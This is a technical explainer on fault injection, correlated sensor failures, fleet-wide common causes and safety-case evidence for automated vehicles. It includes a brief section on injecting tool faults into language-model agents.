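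Overtaking suffered most, according to the paper, because it depends more on a consistent view of the surroundings over time. A tester who tried only vehicle following would have concluded that losing one frame in ten hardly matters. The figures don't distinguish crashes from manoeuvres that the car failed to finish safely, so they aren't hazard rates.

The overtaking results also suggest that single dropped frames cause the failures, assuming that the researchers dropped frames at random. If every dropped frame had the same small chance of spoiling the manoeuvre, doubling the drops from 5% to 10% would reduce success from 73.75% to 0.7375², or 54.4%. The measured figure was 54.58%. If only two dropped frames in a row could spoil it, doubling the drops would produce about four times as many such pairs, and success would fall to 0.7375⁴, or 30%. A loose cable that loses 10% of frames in long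 bursts could give quite different results.

PilotNet did slightly worse than the modular system on sharp turns. The modular system's percentages are consistent with 240 runs each, and if PilotNet had about as many, the four-point gap at the 10% drop rate could be chance. PilotNet is also a simple stand-in for current end-to-end systems. Its designers built it for lane keeping, and the researchers didn't test it on overtaking, so its results are weak evidence about a large network that plans a path through traffic.

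The researchers injected bit flips only into the modular system, putting one, three or five into perception, planning or control. Flips in control reduced success most, followed by flips in planning and then perception. This makes sense because a wrong control command goes straight to the steering or brakes, while later stages and later frames can make up for some perception errors.

The ranking compares equal numbers of flips, but radiation wouldn't distribute them equally. Perception usually needs far more memory and computing than control. If one flip in control is ten times as likely to cause a failure, but perception receives 50 times as many flips, perception will cause five times as many failures.

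The results in the table come from tests that engineers prepared by hand. *FaultGene* estimates that preparation is 72 times faster when its language model writes the tests, based on 12 hours of manual work per type of fault against ten minutes with the model. Running the tests takes as long as before, so the estimated total for 1,000 runs with 20 types of fault falls from 440 hours to 203, a speed-up of 2.16 times.

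The generated tests ranked the three manoeuvres of the modular system in the same order at the higher drop rates, and overtaking success fell from 94.83% to 62.33%. In 16 of the 20 comparisons, their success rates were lower than those of the manual tests, usually by less than three percentage points. This may be because the researchers trained the model on tests in which the fault visibly worsened the driving, and sometimes made a fault more severe to produce that effect. Such a model is useful for finding weaknesses, but its failure percentages will tend to overstate how often the same faults cause failures in ordinary driving.

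### Faults in the tools of language-model agents

A language-model agent also plans in a closed loop. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a booking system, reads the reply and chooses its next step, so one wrong reply can lead to a series of wrong actions. Testers can inject faults more easily here than in an end-to-end driving network, because they can alter the replies as they pass between separate programs.

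Fault injection is fairly new in this field. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares itself with six earlier agent benchmarks. Five of them injected no faults, and the sixth included only partial fault injection.

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reports measured results and lists failures such as a tool that hangs silently, a reply in the wrong format, and a correctly formatted reply with a wrong value. The last is most like a pedestrian reported at the wrong distance, because nothing about the message looks faulty.

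The researchers tested two sizes of one model family in three software set-ups, under three fault conditions, on 25 tasks repeated three times. When they injected faults, the larger model didn't keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, and it completed somewhat fewer tasks. They also found signs that error handling in the surrounding software mattered more than model size. The 1,350 runs gave only 75 for each combination of model, set-up and fault condition. If an agent succeeds about half the time, the margin of error on 75 runs is around 11 percentage points, so the experiment could miss a moderate advantage for either model.

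## Failures shared by redundant channels and by whole fleets

Engineers who can't make one perception system reliable enough often add a second. Suppose a car has a camera system and a LiDAR system, and brakes if either detects a pedestrian. It fails to brake only when both miss the pedestrian. How much the second system helps depends on how often the two fail together, which can't be calculated from their separate failure rates alone.

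### The chance that both channels fail

Let each system, or channel, miss one pedestrian in 10,000, so that its failure probability p is 10⁻⁴ per encounter. If the channels fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian with probability p², or once in 100 million encounters. The correlation ρ measures the departure from independence. It is 0 for independent failures and 1 if the channels always fail together. For two channels with the same p,

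ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

Solving for the joint probability gives

P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p) ≈ ρp + p²

since 1 − p is almost 1. With p at 10⁻⁴, even a small correlation swamps the p² term:

| Correlation | Chance that both channels miss | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 5,000 times |
| 0.01 | about 10⁻⁶ | 99 times |
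| 0.58 | about 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | none |

Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) point out in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* that when p is small, the correlation ρ is almost exactly the probability that one channel fails given that the other has failed. For independent channels that probability would be 0.0001, so even a correlation of 0.01 makes it about 100 times as high.

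A tester who doesn't know how the two channels' failures depend on each other can rely only on an upper bound: the channels can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails. If the LiDAR system misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the camera system misses one in 1,000, both systems miss the same pedestrian at most once in 10,000, which is no better than the rate for the LiDAR system alone.

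### Twenty-seven programs with the same weak spots

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 versions of one program. Students at two American universities had written the versions separately from the same specification. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began.

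Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 130 expected if the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates. Knight, Leveson and Susan Brilliant later found that some programmers had made quite different mistakes that still caused failures on the same inputs.

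Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation the year before. Some inputs are harder than others, and they are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. Averaging over the inputs that occur in service gives

P(one version fails) = E[θ] = p

P(two versions fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The variance can't be negative, so two versions fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The rates are equal only if every input is equally hard. This holds even if the programmers work in different countries and never speak to each other.

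Heavy rain can have the same effect on two perception channels. Suppose that 1% of encounters with pedestrians take place in heavy rain, that each channel misses 1% of those pedestrians, independently of the other, and that neither misses anyone in dry weather. Each channel then misses one pedestrian in 10,000 overall. Both miss 0.01% of the pedestrians in the rain, which is one in a million of all pedestrians. If their failures were independent across all weather, both would miss only one in 100 million. The shared exposure to rain produces the table's correlation of 0.01 without any signal passing between the channels.

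Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions developed by deliberately different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, so

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the two can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, if the camera system fails only in heavy rain and the radar system only beside metal guard rails on dry roads, they never fail together. Separate development alone can't achieve this, so engineers have to choose methods with different weaknesses. They also have to check that the weaknesses differ, since the covariance can also be positive.

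Hardware engineers use a simpler correction, which came out of nuclear safety work in the 1970s. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause and so disable its twin as well. Two identical components fail together with a probability of about

βp + (1 − β)² × p²

For small values this is nearly the formula for correlated channels, with β in place of ρ. IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, includes a checklist for estimating β from features such as physical separation and different suppliers. For sensors it gives values between 1% and 10%, so a second sensor reduces the failure probability by at most a factor of 10 to 100, however reliable each sensor is. Under the assumption of independence, the factor was 10,000.

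The checklist deals with hardware failures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that technical separation can often prevent common causes of failure in hardware and software, but that using sensors with different operating principles can only reduce shared performance limits, not eliminate them. For example, separate power supplies stop one blown fuse from disabling both channels, but they don't reduce the effect of fog on the sensors.

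### Neural networks trained apart

Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether separately developed neural networks fail independently. They trained pairs of small networks on two tasks, recognising handwritten letters and sorting small photographs into ten categories of animals and machines. The networks in each pair had either the same or different training images, architectures and methods of setting the starting weights.

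The correlation between each pair's errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Training on separate images reduced it from 0.71 to about 0.58 for letters, and from about 0.74 to 0.65 for photographs. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. The table compares pairs that shared everything with pairs that shared nothing. The last two columns come from the joint-failure formula, using each pair's average error.

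| Task | Set-up of the two networks | Correlation | Average error | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Same | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Letters | Different | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Photographs | Same | 0.73 | 27.7% | 22% | 8% |
| Photographs | Different | 0.65 | 33.7% | 26% | 11% |

Separate development reduced the correlation, but it didn't make joint failures rarer. The individual networks became less accurate, which cancelled the gain for letters and outweighed it for photographs. A manufacturer that reported only the lower correlation would wrongly suggest that joint failures had become rarer.

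Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to make the two networks' errors less correlated by penalising one during training for repeating the other's mistakes. A strong penalty brought the correlation for letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

The networks were most likely to share the mistakes they made confidently. The correlation between their errors was close to 1 on the test images where they were most certain, compared with 0.23 to 0.45 where they were least certain. Some of the confident errors may come from mislabelled images, where two networks that both gave the right answer would be counted as wrong. But if the pattern also holds for real detectors, a car can't rely on low confidence as a warning that both channels are about to fail.

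Different views of the same object helped more. In another experiment, five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation was about 0.24. All five were wrong on about 3% of digits, roughly 30 times as often as independence predicts. When five networks saw the same image of a letter, all were wrong on about 4%, nearly 7,000 times the prediction. This supports using different sensors, although five angles on a digit only weakly resemble a camera, a LiDAR and a radar.

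All these networks were tiny, and their error rates were hundreds or thousands of times higher than a car could tolerate. Gottschalk and colleagues call the results preliminary and say that the results do not apply directly to physically different sensors. The correlation between two good detectors could be higher than 0.58 or much lower, but the experiments show that a manufacturer can't assume it is zero.

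### Proving that channels are independent

Redundancy can reduce the amount of testing a system needs, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on whether the channels fail independently. If two channels do, showing that each fails at most once in 10,000 encounters is enough to show that they fail together at most once in 100 million. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that testing perception as a single system would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million frames, and three would reduce it to 1.5 million. With a correlation of only 0.01 between channel failures, the requirement would rise to 37 billion frames for two channels and 5 billion for three.

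The tester therefore has to show that the correlation is low, which takes about

N ≈ z² / p_tol

examples, where p_tol is the tolerable probability of a joint failure and z² is about 2.7 for 95% confidence. For a target of 10⁻⁸, that is 270 million encounters. By the rule for failure-free tests, testing the pair directly would take about 300 million, so the shortcut saves almost nothing.

Two redundant channels that each fail about 10,000 times in 100 million encounters will fail together once on average if their failures are independent, and twice if the correlation between their failures is 0.0001. Telling these two cases apart reliably would take many more encounters.

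Ruling out a large correlation takes much less testing. A tester could collect 300 pedestrians that the camera system missed and run the LiDAR system on recordings of the same moments. If the LiDAR system detected all 300, the tester could be 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of the pedestrians that the camera misses, so the two systems together miss at most one pedestrian in a million. Collecting the 300 cases would take about three million encounters. The result would justify claiming that the second channel makes the car 100 times safer, but not 10,000 times safer.

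### Cameras on one side, radar and LiDAR on the other

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, made the best-known case for redundancy in self-driving cars. They want safety-critical perception mistakes to occur less than once in a billion hours, and propose combining separately tested systems to achieve this. If the systems fail almost independently, each needs only about 100,000 hours of data instead of a billion. Mobileye has since built self-driving systems this way, with one complete perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and LiDAR.

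The argument doesn't require perfect independence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow the joint failure probability to be up to c times the product of the separate probabilities, for some modest constant c. Whether the argument holds then depends on the size of c. For channels that each fail once in 10,000 encounters, a correlation of 0.01 makes c about 100, and a correlation of 0.58 makes it about 5,800.

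Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect c to be small because the sensors have different weaknesses. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while irrelevant metal objects can mislead radar but not cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow seem to be a shared weakness of cameras and LiDAR, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the two will make different mistakes. In bad weather a camera may miss an object, whereas a LiDAR may report an object that isn't there because its laser reflects off particles in the air.

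This is a good reason to expect less correlation than between two camera networks, and is the kind of deliberate diversity Littlewood and Miller had in mind. But the reply about weather is incomplete. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of faults in cameras, LiDAR and radar, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) note that fog and rain also weaken and scatter the LiDAR signal. If the signal is weak enough, the LiDAR misses the object, which is the same mistake the camera makes.

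Radar may not be able to fill that gap for pedestrians. *TransCAR* (2023) found that radar missed 36% of labelled cars and 78% of labelled pedestrians in the training set of the nuScenes driving recordings. If a camera missed 5% of pedestrians and the two sensors failed independently, together they would still miss 3.9%, so radar would reduce the misses by only about a fifth. In fog, then, the radar and LiDAR system may have to rely mostly on radar just when the camera system is weakest.

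These rates come from particular radars, which *TransCAR* describes as mounted low with a narrow vertical field of view. Mounting them on the roof might help, and a car that tracks pedestrians over time needs only some of the detections. The rates are also for radar alone, while estimating ρ would require counting how often camera, LiDAR and radar miss the same object. Published counts of that kind are much harder to find than single-sensor miss rates.

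Heat is another possible shared cause. Possenti and colleagues cite separate studies in which temperature shifted the calibration of automotive LiDAR and of automotive radar. Although the two sensors use different physical principles, a hot day could affect both on the same car.

### Allowing for dependence

Berk and colleagues propose putting the dependence into the calculation instead of assuming it away. They consider three identical sensors that decide by majority vote, so the system fails when at least two are wrong. The number of sensors that fail together follows a beta-binomial distribution:

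P(k of n sensors fail) = C(n, k) × B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b)

a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sensors out of n, and B is the beta function. The formula can be read as a version of Eckhardt and Lee's model in which each situation has a hidden difficulty that is the same for all the sensors and is drawn from a beta distribution with average p. For two sensors, the formula reduces to the joint probability p² + ρp(1 − p).

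In a made-up example, each of three sensors makes a dangerous error once in 10 million hours and takes a new measurement every 0.05 seconds. If the errors are independent, a majority of the sensors is wrong 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ times an hour. A correlation of 0.00001 between the sensors' errors raises this rate by a factor of about seven million, to 3 × 10⁻¹² times an hour.

That factor is so large partly because errors are assumed to last 0.05 seconds. If sensors fail independently, the system errs only when two happen to be wrong during the same measurement. Its error rate is then roughly 3λ²Δt, where λ is the error rate of one sensor and Δt is how long an error lasts. If errors last five seconds, as persistent misses can, this rate is 100 times higher. The exact factor therefore means little, but the practical conclusion about testing is sound.

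The next table shows the model's test times for a system that may fail at most once in 10 million hours. Berk and colleagues calculated the times for correlations of 0, 0.0001 and 1, and the other two follow from the same model. All five are for a test in which the sensor makes no errors.

| Correlation between sensors | Error rate allowed for each sensor | Test driving per sensor |
|---|---|---|
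| 0 | one in 20 hours | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 | one in 3,000 hours | 5,900 hours |
| 0.01 | one in 300,000 hours | about 570,000 hours |
| 0.58 | one in 9 million hours | about 17 million hours |
| 1 | one in 10 million hours | 19.2 million hours |

The model improves on a yes-or-no question about independence by replacing it with a number, ρ, that testers can argue about. Betschinske and colleagues include the model among the ways to set a separate target for each channel. But someone still has to supply a value for ρ, and Berk and colleagues expect that demonstrating a low one will take extra test driving, which is consistent with the calculation by Gottschalk and colleagues.

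In *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a German conference paper on validating perception, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) apply the beta-binomial model to a target of one failure in a billion hours. If errors are independent and the system uses a two-out-of-three vote, the target allows each sensor to fail about once in 670 hours, a rate that roughly 1,000 hours of testing could demonstrate. They argue that radar, camera and LiDAR errors should be only weakly dependent because the sensors work on different principles, but they don't measure the dependence. They note that the model can't represent some extreme forms of dependence.

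The same paper points out that one sensor may be out of action for long periods, such as a camera at night or a LiDAR covered in dirt. It suggests assuming that three sensors work for, say, 80% of the time and two for the rest. If the car still requires two sensors to confirm an object, a single miss loses the object whenever only two are working. With each sensor failing once in 670 hours, the car would lose an object about once in 1,700 hours, some 600,000 times as often as the target allows. Letting one sensor confirm an object would avoid those losses, but the car would then react to every ghost that either sensor reported.

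### Injecting the cause instead of the fault

Injecting one fault at a time can't reveal shared causes of failure. Suppose a tester freezes the camera in 1,000 runs, and the LiDAR system detects every pedestrian. The tester then disables the LiDAR in another 1,000 runs, and the camera system detects every pedestrian. These results contain no information about ρ, and more runs of the same kind wouldn't add any, because the tester chose to keep the other channel healthy each time.

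Breaking both channels at once shows what the car does when it is blind, for example whether it slows down and stops. This is worth testing because a car that handles a double failure safely depends less on the channels being independent. But the test doesn't show how often double failures happen.

To learn that, the tester has to inject the cause and let each channel respond. For example, the tester adds the same heavy rain to the camera images and the LiDAR data, runs both perception systems, and counts how often they miss the same pedestrian. In the earlier example, heavy rain accounts for 1% of encounters, and both channels miss the same 0.01% of pedestrians in it. About 30,000 encounters in simulated rain without a joint miss would show that rain causes at most one joint miss per million encounters overall. Showing the same in ordinary driving would take about three million encounters.

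The tester has to apply the same rain to both sensors. If the tester samples the weather separately for each, a run with a wet camera will usually have a dry LiDAR, and the joint miss rate will fall to the one in 100 million that independence predicts, because the sampling itself assumed independence.

Injecting causes also keeps the number of tests manageable. Possenti and colleagues have released a toolkit with 41 ways to corrupt camera images, 27 for LiDAR data and 26 for radar data, each at four levels of severity. Choosing one per sensor gives 28,782 combinations, or about 1.8 million counting severity levels. At five minutes per simulated run, trying them all would take more than 17 years. Most of these combinations would arise only by rare coincidence, whereas a cause such as heavy rain or a hot day determines the state of all three sensors at once.

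Such tests are still uncommon. Possenti and colleagues report that earlier work considered compound faults "only marginally". Their two examples are FADE, the tool that searched for dangerous sensor faults in Apollo, which combines faults that share an environmental cause, and work by another group that added noise to camera and LiDAR data at the same time. Their own classification includes a category for faults that interact. Their toolkit can keep a fault active for a burst of consecutive frames, and it labels every frame with the fault's type and severity. The rates of shared causes have to come from weather records or fleet logs.

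Some shared causes lie outside the sensors. A clock error can shift the time stamps of every sensor, and a wrong map can give both channels the same wrong road layout. If engineers use LiDAR to label the training images for the camera network, that network may learn to ignore whatever the LiDAR can't detect. A tester could inject this labeling problem too, by removing some objects from the labels, retraining both networks and checking whether they now miss the same things. But the tests will leave out any shared cause that nobody has thought of, just as they leave out unknown faults.

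### One software release in every car

The same formula applies to a fleet. Thousands of cars that run the same software are like thousands of channels with identical weaknesses. Adding cars does not make a joint failure less likely, because if one car mishandles a situation, the others probably will too.

In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a Waymo car hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across a turning lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck kept driving, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo later issued a recall and said its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because of the unusual angle between it and the tow truck.

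If such collisions happened at random, say once in a million miles, the chance of another within the next few miles would be a few in a million. But both cars ran the same software and met the same unusual vehicle, so the second collision was unsurprising after the first. An injection test on one simulated car could have revealed the bad prediction if someone had thought to include a badly towed pickup, but it would not have shown that every car passing the pickup would fail the same way.

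Shared software also reduces how much a fleet's mileage can prove. The calculation of how far a car must drive without a death treats each kilometre as a separate trial. When m cars meet the same situation and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the number of independent trials they are worth is

m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.58, a hundred cars passing the same tow truck provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent encounters. A fleet that drives a million miles on the same few hundred streets provides less evidence about rare situations than a million independent miles would. Its results are still useful for common situations on those streets.

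Shared software also has advantages. Waymo fixed the prediction error and had updated its whole fleet by 12 January 2024, about a month after the collisions. Human drivers can't all learn from one crash. But a release can spread a new mistake to every car, as happened with the software that caused cars to drive past stopped school buses.

An average failure rate doesn't show how many cars fail at once. If each car in a fleet of 3,000 has a one in 10,000 chance per day of stopping in the road, and the cars fail independently, one stops about every three days and a tow truck can remove it. If a shared fault always stops them all together, the rate per car is the same, but all 3,000 block the city on the same day, once every 27 years on average.

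Something closer to the second case happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers and traffic lights went dark over much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm what it has detected. So many cars did this at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stood at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service.

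The remote assistants were a backup for the cars' software, but the same power cut made the software less certain and the assistants slower to answer. If 500 cars each request help once every five hours and each answer takes 30 seconds, one assistant would be busy most of the time, and ten would answer almost immediately. If a power cut makes each car request help after every six minutes of driving, ten assistants can't keep up, and the average wait is about 18 minutes.

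To reveal this problem, the tester would have to switch off the traffic lights for a whole simulated fleet that shares a realistic number of assistants. In a simulation of only one car, the car would stop at the dead light, ask for help and get an immediate reply.

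## What injection results can support in a safety argument

If a simulated car stops at a dark traffic light and waits for a remote assistant, its manufacturer can say that the car handled that light safely. The same run is very weak evidence that power cuts will rarely cause crashes. Manufacturers set out such claims in a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim to the evidence for it.

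The table lists four claims that a manufacturer might base on fault injection, from weakest to strongest. The examples are for a car with a main brake controller and a backup.

| Claim | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism claim | A safety mechanism works for a named fault | If the main controller loses power, the backup applies the brakes within 0.2 seconds |
| Search claim | A stated search found no dangerous fault | A search of 100,000 faults in six scenarios found none that stopped the car from braking |
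| Tolerance claim | The system tolerates a stated class of faults | The backup takes over after at least 99.9% of main-controller failures |
| Rate claim | The hazard rate in service is below a number | The car loses its brakes less than once in 100 million hours |

### What each claim needs

A few runs can support a mechanism claim, such as that a backup will slow the car when the main controller fails. The tester cuts the main controller's power, checks that it stopped working, and times the backup's response. The tester should also repeat the run with the backup disabled. If the car slows just as quickly, perhaps because the electric motor is braking it, the original run did not show that the backup works. The claim also assumes that the injection has the same effect as the real fault. Cutting the power cleanly may be a poor imitation of a failing battery, whose voltage can sag for several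 seconds while the controller keeps restarting.

A search claim describes work already done, so it mainly needs good records of the faults, scenarios, software version, number of runs and definition of danger. It assumes very little, but readers can easily mistake it for a claim that no dangerous fault exists. DriveFI, for example, simulated only 561 of 295,200 possible faults. A tester can make the claim more informative by planting faults already known to be dangerous. If the search finds only 12 of 20 planted faults and no others, that is weak evidence of safety. Finding all 20 and no others would be better evidence, provided the unknown faults are no harder to find than the planted ones.

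A tolerance claim covers faults that nobody injected, so the tester has to try the whole class or draw a random sample from it. By the rule of three, supporting the 99.9% in the table at 95% confidence takes 3,000 runs without a failure. The sample has to cover driving situations as well as faults, and even then a high average can make a weakness easy to miss. If ice accounts for 0.1% of driving, the system can reach 99.9% even though its backup always fails on ice.

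A mathematical proof could cover a whole class of faults without sampling. Farooqui and Sangchoolie explored this for two simulated vehicles, one following the other along a 750-metre road. They modelled the vehicles' controllers in a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. They used it to identify faulty settings that could lead to a collision or speeding, which a traffic simulator could then check. Even in this small example, the number of possible states became a serious problem. They also tried to learn a model automatically from the simulator, but the learning often did not finish. A proof about a model also applies to the real car only if the model matches it.

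A claim about the hazard rate needs the most evidence, because the hazard-rate formula also requires how often each important fault occurs, in what situations, and how often it coincides with other faults.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262 grades hazards from A to D and recommends fault injection more strongly for the higher grades. Many of these tests support mechanism claims, because engineers specify how the system should react to a fault and then inject the fault to check.

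For grade D, which usually applies to a loss of braking, ISO 26262 sets a target that random hardware failures cause the hazard no more than about once in 100 million hours. At least 99% of the relevant hardware's failures must also be either unable to cause the hazard by themselves or covered by a safety mechanism. Injection can measure that coverage but not the failure rates. The standard deals with shared causes of failure in a separate, mainly qualitative analysis.

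ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, and treats known and unknown scenarios separately. According to Betschinske and colleagues, engineers evaluate known dangerous scenarios by testing parts such as sensors and the planner, then the complete system. For unknown scenarios, the standard recommends exploring real roads and testing fleets over long periods. Injection can reproduce known scenarios, such as low sun blinding the camera, but helps much less with unknown ones. The standard also requires monitoring after release, including checking whether the earlier estimate of remaining risk was accurate.

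ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts and extends these two standards for machine learning in road vehicles. It covers hardware errors, development mistakes and inadequate outputs from a network that is running as designed. Injection can imitate the hardware errors, but estimating how often the network will produce a bad output without any fault requires data that represent real driving conditions.

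UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but sets no particular test or pass mark for road safety. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold once the product is in use. For the two brake controllers, an indicator could be the number of times both record a fault within the same hour.

### The UN rules of 2026

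The UN forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as regulation number 185. WP.29 also adopted a parallel global technical regulation under a different treaty, to which the United States belongs. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in that treaty then starts its own process to bring some or all of the text into national law, and can notify WP.29 if it decides it can't.

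Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the two drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Driverless systems must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must respond appropriately to normal situations, critical situations and failures, according to *UN automated driving regulation*, by the law firm Shoosmiths.

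Under these requirements, a manufacturer could use mechanism and tolerance claims from fault injection to show how its car responds to failures. A June 2026 proposal to amend the global technical regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to describe that response, including any fallback or redundancy, and to document the limitations of each simulation toolchain. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, which matters because most injection campaigns run in simulation.

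Being as safe as a careful driver implies nearly a rate claim, but without a specific number, much will depend on how authorities judge the argument. The guidance on what evidence to provide was still a draft in spring 2026, and the working group planned to refine it in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

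### What a developer's safety case shows

Aurora, an American developer of driverless lorries, published the framework of its safety case in 2021. The framework's overall claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five principles support this claim, one of which is that the vehicle should be fail-safe, meaning it remains acceptably safe when faults and failures occur.

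The fail-safe principle is a tolerance claim, and fault injection is an obvious way to test it. But the framework sets out claims without giving results. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know which faults Aurora injected and in which situations, how it chose them, how many runs it did and what it counted as safe. A demonstration in which a lorry loses a sensor and pulls over would support only a mechanism claim for that sensor. Even complete injection results would not support a rate claim without Aurora's records of how often each fault occurs.

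### Ten ways to shorten road tests

Road testing can support a rate claim without a list of faults, but it takes a very long time. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to shorten it. For each, they considered whether anyone can calculate how much driving it saves, what could make the result invalid, what engineers still need before they can use it, and how much access to the system's internals it requires. They stress that their ratings are subjective.

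An example in ISO 21448 allows an emergency brake to fire by mistake no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. This limit is stricter than necessary, because most mistaken braking harms nobody. Suppose another vehicle is following closely in one out of ten cases of mistaken braking, and hits the car in one out of five of those. Mistaken braking can then be 50 times as frequent as the acceptable collision rate, so the test can be 50 times shorter.

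That calculation depends on conditions when the brake activates. If dense traffic confuses the sensors, a vehicle may be following closely in half the cases instead of a tenth. Mistaken braking would then cause five times as many collisions as the tester calculated.

Testers can also reduce the driving needed by counting events that come before the hazard. An emergency braking system may wrongly predict many collisions for each one that makes it brake. The tester can estimate how often false predictions occur and, separately, how often one leads to braking. Fault injection divides the problem in the same way. The chances of error in the two estimates add up, so two estimates at 97.5% confidence support a combined result at 95%. Betschinske and colleagues consider research on such precursors particularly important because it also shows how the system behaves internally.

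Redundancy scored well on two of the four criteria, because the saving is easy to calculate and no major part of the method is missing. However, the tester needs full knowledge of the system's internal structure to look for shared weaknesses, and overlooking one could invalidate the result. Betschinske and colleagues also point out that a complete second channel for something as complex as emergency braking is rarely affordable or desirable, so the method usually applies only to parts of a system.

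Virtual field testing, already common in the industry, replays recorded drives through new software. If engineers have validated the replay, it can save a new road test after each software change. Replay is a problem with new hardware because a camera with a different resolution or mounting position would have recorded something different. In 2021 a supplier announced a way to convert old recordings into what new sensors would have captured, but Betschinske and colleagues found no public details of how it works. Old recordings also become less representative as traffic changes.

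High-yield routes concentrate road tests on places where problems are more likely. Importance sampling could in principle correct for this choice, but Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had applied it to real test routes. Road layout, weather and traffic can all affect the result, so it is difficult to describe how often each combination occurs in normal driving. Collecting the data could take as much driving as the method was supposed to save. A route may also have had many failures by coincidence. The safest way to reduce test driving is to skip conditions in which the system is certain to be inactive.

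The statistical shortcuts have limits too. Sequential testing lets a tester continue after a failure instead of starting again, which can save driving. But for a sequential test to pass a system sooner than the ordinary failure-free test does at 99% confidence, the tester would have to accept a more than 92% chance of rejecting a system that is good enough. Lowering the required confidence also shortens the test, but it leaves the manufacturer less sure that the system is safe. ISO 21448's example uses 67%, and by the standard's formula, 99% would require about 4.2 times as much driving (Betschinske and colleagues give 4.6).

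Extreme value analysis estimates the rate of collisions from the closest near-collisions. Betschinske and colleagues find it promising and cite studies whose estimates agreed with traffic statistics after much less driving than a failure-free test needs. However, the estimate depends heavily on how the tester measures closeness.

None of the ten methods is both widely accepted and fully developed, and none can fully replace field testing. Even scenario-based testing, which many researchers expect to become the main method, needs recordings from real roads to show that its scenarios cover what cars encounter.

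### A worked argument for a braking system

The two brake controllers provide an example of how to combine the evidence to argue that a car loses its brakes less than once in 100 million hours, or 10 times in a billion hours. This claim covers only cases in which the main controller fails and the backup doesn't take over. Cases in which the car never tries to brake because it didn't detect a pedestrian need a separate argument. The numbers below are invented.

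Let λ be the rate at which the main controller fails. Let β be the share of those failures whose cause also disables the backup, and u the chance that a working backup fails to take over. Then

rate of brake loss = λ × (β + (1 − β) × u)

The car tests the backup at the start of every drive, so the chance that the backup has already failed by coincidence is a few in a million, small enough to ignore.

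The manufacturer injects 3,700 main-controller failures, chosen at random to match the recorded kinds and situations, and the backup takes over every time. This shows, with 97.5% confidence, that u is at most 0.1%. Field records for the same controller in older cars contain 12 failures in 4 million hours, or 3 per million hours. With so few failures, the true rate could be from 1.6 to 5.2 per million hours. The upper limit of 5.2 also has 97.5% confidence, so for any given β, the two results together support an upper limit on brake loss at 95% confidence.

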